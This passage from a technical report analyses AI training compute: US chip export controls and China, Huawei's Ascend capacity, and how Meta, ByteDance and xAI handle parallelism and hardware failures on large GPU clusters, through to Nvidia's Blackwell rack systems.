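The H20 is much worse than the H800 for training. At V3's MFU, the run that took DeepSeek 54 days would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s. The H20 would probably reach a higher MFU, because it has full-speed NVLink and 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth but does arithmetic much more slowly than the H800. Even at twice the MFU, the run would take about six months. The H20's high bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed also makes it well suited to running finished models.

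The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that covered most of this period.

In December 2025, the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers, with the government taking 25% of the sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how much this could narrow the gap between the B300, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, and the best chip Nvidia could export. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best export before the change, and 3.54 times that of the H200. The gap in TPP per dollar would shrink less, from 5.16 to 2.57 times.

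The gap of 3.54 is the same as it would have been under the 2022 rule, because the H800 and H200 have equally fast processors. But the H200 is better for training because it has more memory and NVLink at the full 900 GB/s.

These ratios are too high as a measure of training speed, because the B300 gets its highest TPP in FP4 and most training still uses BF16 or FP8. In BF16, the B300 is 15 to 17 times as fast as the H20 and roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the H200. The comparison also ends with chips released in 2025, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips have since widened the gap again.

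Far fewer H200s reached China than the policy allowed. Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips there, and BIS approved 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped." AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s.

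By then the Chinese government was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

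Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them. If each chip cost $33,000, the original price of an H100, those sales would be about 73,000 chips, or a twelfth of the number BIS had approved.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use chips they weren't allowed to buy by renting them in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule sets the threshold at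 a combined TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek's V3 cluster had nearly three times the threshold amount. About 214 B300s would reach it. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a cluster between several buildings. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US companies. According to the rule, chips sent to these countries are at higher risk of being passed on illegally. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from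 data centres in Southeast Asia. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

The same rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the system.

### Huawei's chips and the Horinger data centre

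Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei's bigger problem is how few chips it can make. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that its production was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027.

Epoch AI is more pessimistic about Huawei because of memory, which US rules have also restricted since 2024. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying these figures puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. More memory would help Huawei, but its processors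 would still be much slower than Nvidia's.

Huawei's largest known concentration of these chips is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. The first building opened by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 the site had reached 81,000, using Ascend 910B and 910C chips. This is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

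According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site in August 2024 was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size about two years later. Horinger also uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas an eight-GPU H100 server draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. That is very slow compared with the growth of the world record, which has taken seven months to double.

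Horinger is still large compared with the cluster that trained V3. If all of its chips could work on one job at 20% MFU, it could repeat V3's main training run in less than three days.

Whether they could do that depends partly on software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Running a finished model is easier. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system that joins 384 Ascend chips. The larger number of chips partly makes up for their slower speed.

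There is little public evidence of frontier training on Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable lab, Zhipu AI, that documented using them for training. But Hugging Face could find no hardware information for at least 40% of top models, so other labs may have used Ascend without disclosing it. Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

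### Whether the controls slow Chinese labs

The best evidence that export controls limited what DeepSeek could train comes from the company's own network. Zhao and colleagues write that the network's design could support 16,384 GPUs but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. At the same efficiency, 16,384 GPUs could have matched the total computation reported for GPT-4 in about six weeks, while DeepSeek's 2,048 would need nearly a year.

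Supporters of the controls also point to how much US chips could add to China's supply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. BIS approved less than a third of that number, and few of those chips arrived, so this remains an argument about what looser controls would do.

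The main counterargument is that scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of a company countering restrictions with innovation. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks and needed about a sixth of the computation reported for GPT-4.

But the controls explain little of that saving. Most of it came from the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek had already used in V2 and which OpenAI had reportedly used for GPT-4. DeepSeek was also a start-up competing with much richer companies, so it would have had reason to save computation even with access to any chip. Avoiding tensor parallelism was a clear response to the H800, but it made up for slower links between chips, a weakness the H100 doesn't have. DeepSeek would probably have done at least as well with faster links.

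V3 is also a test of the weaker 2022 rule, which left DeepSeek with chips that had the full arithmetic speed of the H100. DeepSeek could work around their slow links with better software, but a schedule like DualPipe can't make up for the H20's lower arithmetic speed. A lab limited to H20s would need almost seven times as many chips to match the peak speed of an H800 cluster.

The case that controls encourage domestic chips is stronger. Chinese companies have a good reason to buy from Huawei when the US government can halt Nvidia's sales at any time, as it did in April 2025. James writes that by August 2026, domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market and the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions, but Epoch AI's figures on memory and the size of Horinger don't support this. Beijing's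 limits on H200 imports suggest that it would promote Chinese chips even if Washington allowed more sales.

Del Sozzo and colleagues think the gap is unlikely to last. They compare the controls to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the technology spreading to the United States and continental Europe. But a delay can still matter when the record for computing capacity in one data centre doubles every seven months.

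Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate a group of rich democracies they call the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models. Chips may matter less than supporters of the controls assume, or Chinese labs may have had more access to US chips than the rules were meant to allow. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which Nvidia can't sell to China, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks this may have happened in data centres abroad. If so, China is level in models partly because its labs rented US chips, and the February 2027 licensing deadline for existing data centres will affect those labs more than the end of H200 sales did.

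## Training on 16,000 to 200,000 H100s, 2024 and 2025

DeepSeek designed its network for 16,384 GPUs but trained V3 on 2,048. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024. By that September, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. Hardware or software in clusters this large fails every few hours or even several times an hour, so training speed depends on how quickly a lab recovers from failures as well as on MFU.

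### How Meta divided Llama 3 405B

Llama 3 405B is a dense model that Meta trained in BF16. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the computing budget determined the model's size. Meta trained small models with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, found the best size for each budget, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The answer was 402 billion parameters, and Meta settled on 405 billion. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token then gives the amount of text:

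3.8 × 10^25 / (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 15.6 trillion tokens

Meta connected its eight-GPU servers with Ethernet, at the same 50 GB/s per GPU as InfiniBand. A pod of 3,072 GPUs had enough switches for every GPU to use its full network speed at once. Eight pods made up a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to communicate across pods at full speed.

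*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta chose the layout. Each batch had 16 million tokens, or 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens, so at least eight GPUs had to share each text. Tensor parallelism let the eight GPUs in a server share a text, and splitting the work across more GPUs would have required the slower network between servers.

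The model also had to fit in memory. Meta could have divided the weights among all the GPUs, as in the last stage of ZeRO, but each GPU would then have had to fetch weights over the network. With a text of 8,192 tokens, a GPU does only 8,192 FLOP in the forward pass for each byte of weights it fetches. An H100 at peak speed does about 19,800 FLOP in the time its network card takes to receive a byte, so fetching the weights would have taken 2.4 times as long as the arithmetic at that speed.

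Meta used 16 pipeline stages instead. Each copy of the model ran on 128 GPUs, and 128 copies filled the cluster. Meta split the optimiser state and gradients across the copies but kept a full set of weights in each copy, which took up about 6.3 GB on each GPU. With some further savings, this left enough memory to store all the activations for texts of 8,192 tokens, so the GPUs didn't have to recompute any.

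With 16 stages and 16 microbatches of one text each, an ordinary pipeline would be idle 48% of the time. Meta gave each stage up to eight separate layers and passed every microbatch through the pipeline once for each layer. By the same formula, that cuts the idle share to about 10%:

15 / (15 + 8 × 16) ≈ 0.10

The first stage has the extra work of turning tokens into vectors, and the last has the extra work of turning vectors into predictions, so Meta removed one layer from each. This left the model with 126 layers instead of the planned 128.

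Near the end of training, Meta lengthened the texts in steps to 131,072 tokens. A batch then contained only 128 texts, one for each copy of the model, which would have left most of the pipeline empty. Meta reduced the number of copies to eight and divided each text among 16 groups of GPUs, a form of data parallelism called context parallelism. The groups have to exchange data because attention for each token uses earlier tokens, which may be held by other groups. Later tokens take more computation because more tokens precede them. To balance the work, Meta cut each text into 32 pieces and gave every group one piece from the first half and the matching piece from the second.

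| GPUs | Text length (tokens) | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 380 | 38% |

Meta matched each form of parallelism to a part of the network according to how much it communicates and how long the GPUs have to wait for it. Tensor parallelism stayed on NVLink, as usual. Context parallelism had the next priority for fast links, followed by pipeline parallelism. Data parallelism can exchange gradients while the GPUs do other calculations, so it could use the slow links between pods.

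MFU fell when Meta doubled the number of GPUs because the batch stayed the same size. Each copy of the model processed 16 texts instead of 32, which left more idle time in the pipeline. Even so, each H100 did about 2.7 times as much work per second as each A100 had when Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. That is fairly close to the 3.2-fold difference in peak speed, given that the new cluster had eight times as many chips.

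### Why one failed chip stops a run

Meta's run was synchronous, so every GPU had to finish a training step before any could start the next. If one GPU fails, its copy of the model can't finish the step, and the other 127 copies wait for gradients that never arrive. They can't continue without the failed copy, because Nvidia's standard communication software fixes the list of participants when the job starts.

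Engineers therefore have to restart every GPU from the last checkpoint, as they did with OPT-175B, and the run loses the work done since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss, but saving them can also interrupt training. If saving takes c seconds, checkpoints are t seconds apart, failures are M seconds apart on average and a restart takes R seconds, then approximately:

share of time lost = c/t + t/(2M) + R/M

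The middle term is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The sum of the first two terms is smallest when t = √(2cM). Suppose saving a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and a restart takes 10 minutes. With a failure every three hours, the best interval is about eight minutes, and the run loses 10% of its time. With a failure every half hour, the best interval is about three minutes, and the run loses 44% of its time, mostly to restarts.

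A checkpoint of Llama 3 405B takes up about 5.7 TB at 14 bytes per parameter. Meta's storage system could write 2 TB per second, so saving a checkpoint would take about three seconds.

### 419 interruptions in 54 days

Meta published a record of failures for 54 days of the run. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU without a break, 54 days of training comes to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the whole run must have taken longer. The run had 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones in those 54 days, and Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148, HBM caused 72, and six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error.

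Meta's table gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%. The percentage is probably wrong, since the counts in the table add up to 419. The same mistake lowers Meta's total for all GPU problems, including HBM, from 64% to 58.7%.

Training still took up more than 90% of the time, and only three interruptions required significant work from engineers. Automatic systems handled the others.

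The 419 interruptions work out at one about every 3.1 hours, or one for every 50,700 GPU-hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour:

3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours

H100s don't seem to have failed more often than A100s overall. At the BLOOM team's rate of one or two GPU failures a week on 384 A100s, Meta would have had between 330 and 660 in this period. It had 268, including memory faults.

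H100 memory fails more often than A100 memory. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) compared 448 A100s and 608 H100s at the University of Illinois and found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per H100. Most of the difference comes from memory size, because these H100s had 96 GB and the A100s had 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the H100's error rate was only about a third higher. If the same per-gigabyte rates apply to the 80 GB versions of both chips, which labs more often used for large runs, an H100 would have about 1.3 times as many of these errors as an A100. The figures are rough, since they come from 34 errors on the A100s and 24 on the H100s.

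Cui and colleagues found that the H100's other hardware was more reliable. The A100s had 1,922 NVLink errors and the H100s had none, although the study followed the H100s for only 146 days, compared with 895 for the A100s. Both A100 and H100 servers were available more than 99% of the time.

Large clusters also strain their power supply. Thousands of GPUs can stop or start calculating at once, for example when they all wait for a checkpoint. When this happened at Meta, the data centre's power use suddenly rose or fell by tens of megawatts.

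### Silent errors

Silent data corruption is much rarer than an ordinary failure but harder to deal with, because it doesn't stop the job as a crash does. If a chip miscalculates a gradient, the copies of the model add the wrong number to their sum, and all of them make the same bad update.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Silent corruption and other numerical errors interrupted it 37 times. Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, but some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped in value by more than 10 million. To find such servers, Meta repeats a short training run on a machine, using settings that should make the results identical, and looks for differences.

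*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this corruption a model can tolerate. The researchers simulated permanent defects in the H100's circuits, recorded which bits each defect changed, and introduced the same errors into 7,664 training runs. The models withstood infrequent errors well, but some defects made training diverge even at moderate error rates, depending on the circuit and the number format. *LLM-PRISM* also cites an estimate from Google that silent corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two.

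### Restarting faster

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent up to 97% of its time on useful training, the best published result for a long run. ByteDance's earlier system, MegaScale, reached just over 90%.

Much of the improvement came from spending less time looking for the exact cause of a failure. A job that hangs may give no error message until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes, and ByteDance once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a hang by hand. The new system compares what the program is doing on each server and removes the whole group that looks abnormal, including servers that may be healthy. Standby servers that have already passed their tests take over.

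The system also saves a checkpoint after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. It stores backup copies on servers that are unlikely to fail together, so a restart loses little work and doesn't have to fetch terabytes from remote storage.

Across ByteDance's training jobs over three months, 17% of incidents were deliberate interruptions, in which engineers stopped a run to change its code or data. The company now delays some of these changes until a failure stops the run anyway.

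ByteDance's 97% result on 9,600 GPUs may not hold on 100,000. If its chips failed as often as Meta's did in the Llama 3 run, each interruption lost ByteDance about 9.5 minutes. At that failure rate, 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every half hour, and the same delays would waste nearly a third of the time.

### Continuing without the failed chips

Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time training, even with full restarts. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. The causes had changed too:

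| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| HBM | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| PCIe devices | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Silent corruption or numerical errors | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| All unexpected interruptions | 419 | 678 |

Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in faulty GPUs to fixes for particular faults and to quick removal of chips that misbehave.

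They concluded that full restarts would no longer work at 100,000 GPUs, because restarts also take longer on a larger cluster. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A complete restart took up to ten minutes.

Their solution is to let the rest of the cluster continue when one copy of the model fails. In their test, 98,000 H100s in four buildings trained 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters. Each copy used 8,192 GPUs in one building, and only the gradient exchange crossed between buildings. The system handles a failure as follows:

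1. The healthy copies notice that a partner hasn't responded for 60 seconds.
2. They rebuild the gradient exchange without it, repeat the interrupted step if necessary and continue with 11 copies.
3. Meanwhile, the failed copy gets replacement servers and restarts.
4. It fetches the current weights and optimiser state directly from a healthy copy while the others train on the next batch.
5. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the same sum as the others, makes the same update and is back in step with them.

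The standard communication software couldn't add or remove participants in this way, so Meta wrote its own for the gradient exchange. CPUs manage the connections, and the GPUs only move the data. When nothing failed, the system didn't slow training, which ran at about 450 TFLOP/s per GPU.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the system would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. They assume a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart wastes ten of those minutes. With the new system, all the GPUs stop for three minutes, and 11 of the 12 copies train for the other seven:

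(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The result depends heavily on the 18 minutes. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 100,000 GPUs would fail only about every 50 minutes. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite an earlier projection of one failure every 0.23 hours for 131,072 GPUs, which also comes to 18 minutes at 100,000, so Meta's figure may have the same origin. The same calculation with other failure rates gives:

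| Failure rate per chip | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs | Training time with full restarts | Training time with Meta's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assumption | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 3 run | 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

The three-minute stall is also uncertain because Meta ran only one full-size test. In that test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when a copy failed and for another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined. The estimate of three minutes in total appears to depend on two fixes that Meta made afterwards and hadn't yet tested at full size. With the measured stalls and a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would spend about 72% of its time training.

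Training with a copy missing could also have harmed the model, because some steps use less data. Meta tested this on 256 H100s with mixture-of-experts models that use 3 billion parameters per token. Repeatedly removing copies caused short-term fluctuations, but the final models were about as good as those trained without interruption. The result is encouraging, but these models were far smaller than those a lab would train on 100,000 GPUs.

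Many failures stop the training program without disabling the hardware. At ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. Kim and colleagues designed a system for such failures, Leto, which keeps the model's state in memory outside the training program, where a replacement program that is already running can pick it up. In tests on up to 72 A100s, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, it kept the job training over 95% of the time.

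*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that groups of GPUs do some of each other's work in advance, so that the rest can cover for a group that fails. This requires two to three times as much computation, so it makes sense only if failures would otherwise waste more than half of the cluster's time. Lee and colleagues simulated the method for clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs.

### Colossus 1, Grok 3 and Grok 4

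xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, started up its Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. By February 2025 it had grown to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed per chip that Meta reached with Llama 3, the original 100,000 could have repeated the whole Llama 3 405B run in 11 days, not counting failures.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, over four times the total reported for GPT-4. At Meta's speed, 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s and about six months on the 16,384 that Meta used.

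Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3 405B, and that it used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. The cost works out to about $2 per H100-hour, the same price DeepSeek assumed for V3, but Grok 4 used 88 times as many hours.

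xAI hasn't published these totals. Epoch AI based the estimate of H100-hours on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. The figures for FLOP and H100-hours also don't fit together easily:

5 × 10^26 / (246 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 565 × 10^12 FLOP/s per H100

A rate of 565 TFLOP/s per GPU is 57% of the H100's BF16 peak, compared with the 38 to 43% that Meta reached. Training in FP8 could explain the difference, since the same rate is only 29% of the FP8 peak. Otherwise, the FLOP total may be too high. At Meta's 400 TFLOP/s, 246 million GPU-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

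Reinforcement learning makes the total even less certain. Grok 4's training relied heavily on this method, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A chip performs fewer FLOP in an hour of generating text than in an hour of ordinary training.

Estimates for other labs' models can be even less certain. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, but calls the figure speculative and thinks the true value was probably between 0.5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26.

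### A site is larger than a run

We can't infer how many chips trained Grok 3 or Grok 4 from the size of Colossus 1. The site reached 200,000 H100-equivalents the same month xAI released Grok 3, so the last chips added could have contributed little to that model's training. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would have taken 51 days on 200,000 H100s or 103 days on 100,000, and we can't determine from the total alone which is closer.

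Labs also need chips for experiments, smaller models and serving users. Meta used at most 16,384 of the roughly 24,000 GPUs in its Llama 3 cluster. Its later job used about 32,000, and its run on 98,000 was a short test. Training at that size is possible, but there is much less public evidence that labs kept a single job going for months on 100,000 or more H100s than one might expect from the size of their sites.

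Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data centre could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. A lab might use that capacity for many separate jobs, but to put all of it into one run, it would have to solve the problems with batch size and failures that Meta faced.

A data center can also have room for more chips than are working inside it. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected xAI's next site, Colossus 2, to have space and power for the world's largest cluster before xAI had raised the money to buy the GPUs.

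## Blackwell and Rubin rack systems, 2025 and 2026

xAI's first 100,000 H100s filled about 12,500 servers, and NVLink connected only the eight GPUs inside each one. All other traffic used a network with about a ninth of NVLink's speed. Nvidia's next chip, Blackwell, reached labs in large numbers in 2025 and is about two and a half times as fast as the H100. Nvidia also began selling it in a new kind of system, the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs. Its successor, Rubin, started shipping in autumn 2026. It keeps the 72-GPU rack but has much faster memory and low-precision arithmetic.

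### Two dies in one chip

The machines that print chips can cover at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. The H100's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits, already measures 814 square millimetres, so Nvidia couldn't make it much bigger. Blackwell also uses a refined version of the H100's manufacturing process, which fits only slightly more transistors into the same area. Nvidia therefore put two full-size dies in one package. Each die has 104 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion on the H100.

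The second die accounts for most of the gain in speed. Each die is about 1.26 times as fast as an H100 in BF16:

1.26 × 2 ≈ 2.5

A 10-terabyte-per-second link joins the two dies. That is more than five times the chip's NVLink bandwidth and more than its total memory bandwidth, so software can treat the pair as a single GPU. Two dies also provide more edge space for memory stacks, and Blackwell has eight stacks, compared with five on the H100.

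| | H100 | Blackwell (in GB200) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak, dense | 989 TFLOP/s | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 2.5 |
| FP8 peak, dense | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 5,000 TFLOP/s | 2.5 |
| FP4 peak, dense | not supported | 10,000 TFLOP/s | |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 186 GB | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
| NVLink bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 2.0 |
| InfiniBand, per GPU and direction | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 1.0 |
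| Power limit | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1.7 |
| GPUs joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 | 9.0 |

Memory bandwidth grew almost as much as arithmetic speed in this generation. Blackwell needs about 313 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy in BF16, compared with 295 for the H100. Steps limited by memory bandwidth, such as normalisation, therefore speed up nearly as much as the large matrix multiplications.

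The reference run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which took 215 days on 16,384 A100s and 68 days on as many H100s, becomes:

3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 2,500 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400) ≈ 27 days

With the same 30% gain from FP8 as before, the run takes 21 days. The Blackwell GPUs would draw up to 20 megawatts, compared with 11.5 for the H100s, but use about 13 gigawatt-hours over the BF16 run instead of 19. Over 95 days of continuous running, they could do 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times the total reported for GPT-4.

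These figures assume that MFU stays at 40%, which is harder to achieve on a faster chip. The InfiniBand connection in a GB200 system is no faster than an H100's, so each GPU can send only 40% as much data over it per FLOP as an H100 can. A lab therefore has to keep more of the traffic on NVLink.

### What 72 connected GPUs allow

A GB200 NVL72 has 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes how 18 NVLink switch chips connect all 72 GPUs. Every GPU has one link to each switch chip, so data can travel from any GPU to any other through a single switch.

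The links run through more than 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack. Copper uses less power than optical fibre, but at these speeds it works only over a metre or two, so Nvidia has to pack the GPUs close together. The rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, as much as a dozen H100 servers, and needs liquid cooling.

Together the 72 GPUs have 13.4 terabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 840 billion parameters, before counting activations. The limit for an eight-GPU H100 server is 40 billion.

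The rack helps mixture-of-experts models most. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer of V3 over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and all 64 would fit in one NVL72 rack. On the H800s, sending a token to its experts and back took up to 2.1 microseconds per layer over InfiniBand, while the arithmetic took about 3. Blackwell would finish the arithmetic in 1.2 microseconds at the same MFU, so with InfiniBand the GPU would have to wait for the network even if communication and arithmetic overlapped perfectly. At full NVLink speed, sending the token separately to all eight of its experts and back takes about 0.19 microseconds.

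A model designed for the rack therefore wouldn't need V3's limit of four servers per token, so its router could always pick the highest-scoring experts. Its designers could also use more experts per token or more experts in total.

Dense models gain less. When eight GPUs share the layers of a GPT-3-sized model, the NVLink traffic for each text takes about 5 milliseconds on Blackwell and the arithmetic takes 14. The traffic takes 34% as long as the arithmetic, up from 27% on the H100, because NVLink bandwidth only doubled. Spreading each layer over 64 GPUs would make this ratio much worse, because each GPU would do an eighth of the arithmetic, in less than 2 milliseconds, but still exchange about as much data as before. A lab training a dense model on these racks would probably limit tensor parallelism to small groups of GPUs and use the remaining NVLink capacity for other traffic, such as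 context-parallel exchanges.

### DeepSeek's calculation for generating text

The difference between InfiniBand and NVLink matters most when a finished model generates text. A training batch has millions of tokens, so the GPUs can process some while others cross the network. A model writing an answer has to finish each token before starting the next, and every token passes through all the layers in order.

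Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek worked out how fast V3 could generate text if only the network held it back. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts, the eight that the router picks and one that all tokens use. The GPU sends each token's vector of about 7,000 entries in FP8 and gets the result back in BF16, so one exchange takes:

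(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 / 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

The GPUs alternate between two groups of tokens, computing one while the other is in transit. Even if the computation takes no longer than the exchange, a layer takes two exchanges, or 242 microseconds. V3 has 61 layers:

61 × 242 microseconds ≈ 14.76 milliseconds per token

That is about 67 tokens per second for each user. NVLink in a GB200 rack carries 900 GB/s in each direction, so the exchange takes 6.7 microseconds and the minimum time per token falls to 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

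Zhao and colleagues call the second figure purely theoretical, and a real rack couldn't reach it. V3 has 256 experts per layer for the router to choose from, so each of the 72 GPUs would have to hold three or four of them and read all their weights from memory. In FP8, each GPU's share of the model is about 9.3 GB, which takes 1.2 milliseconds to read at 8 TB/s. Memory would then be the tighter limit. But 1.2 milliseconds is less than a tenth of the InfiniBand figure, so the rack still removes the network as the bottleneck.

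### Why reinforcement learning benefits

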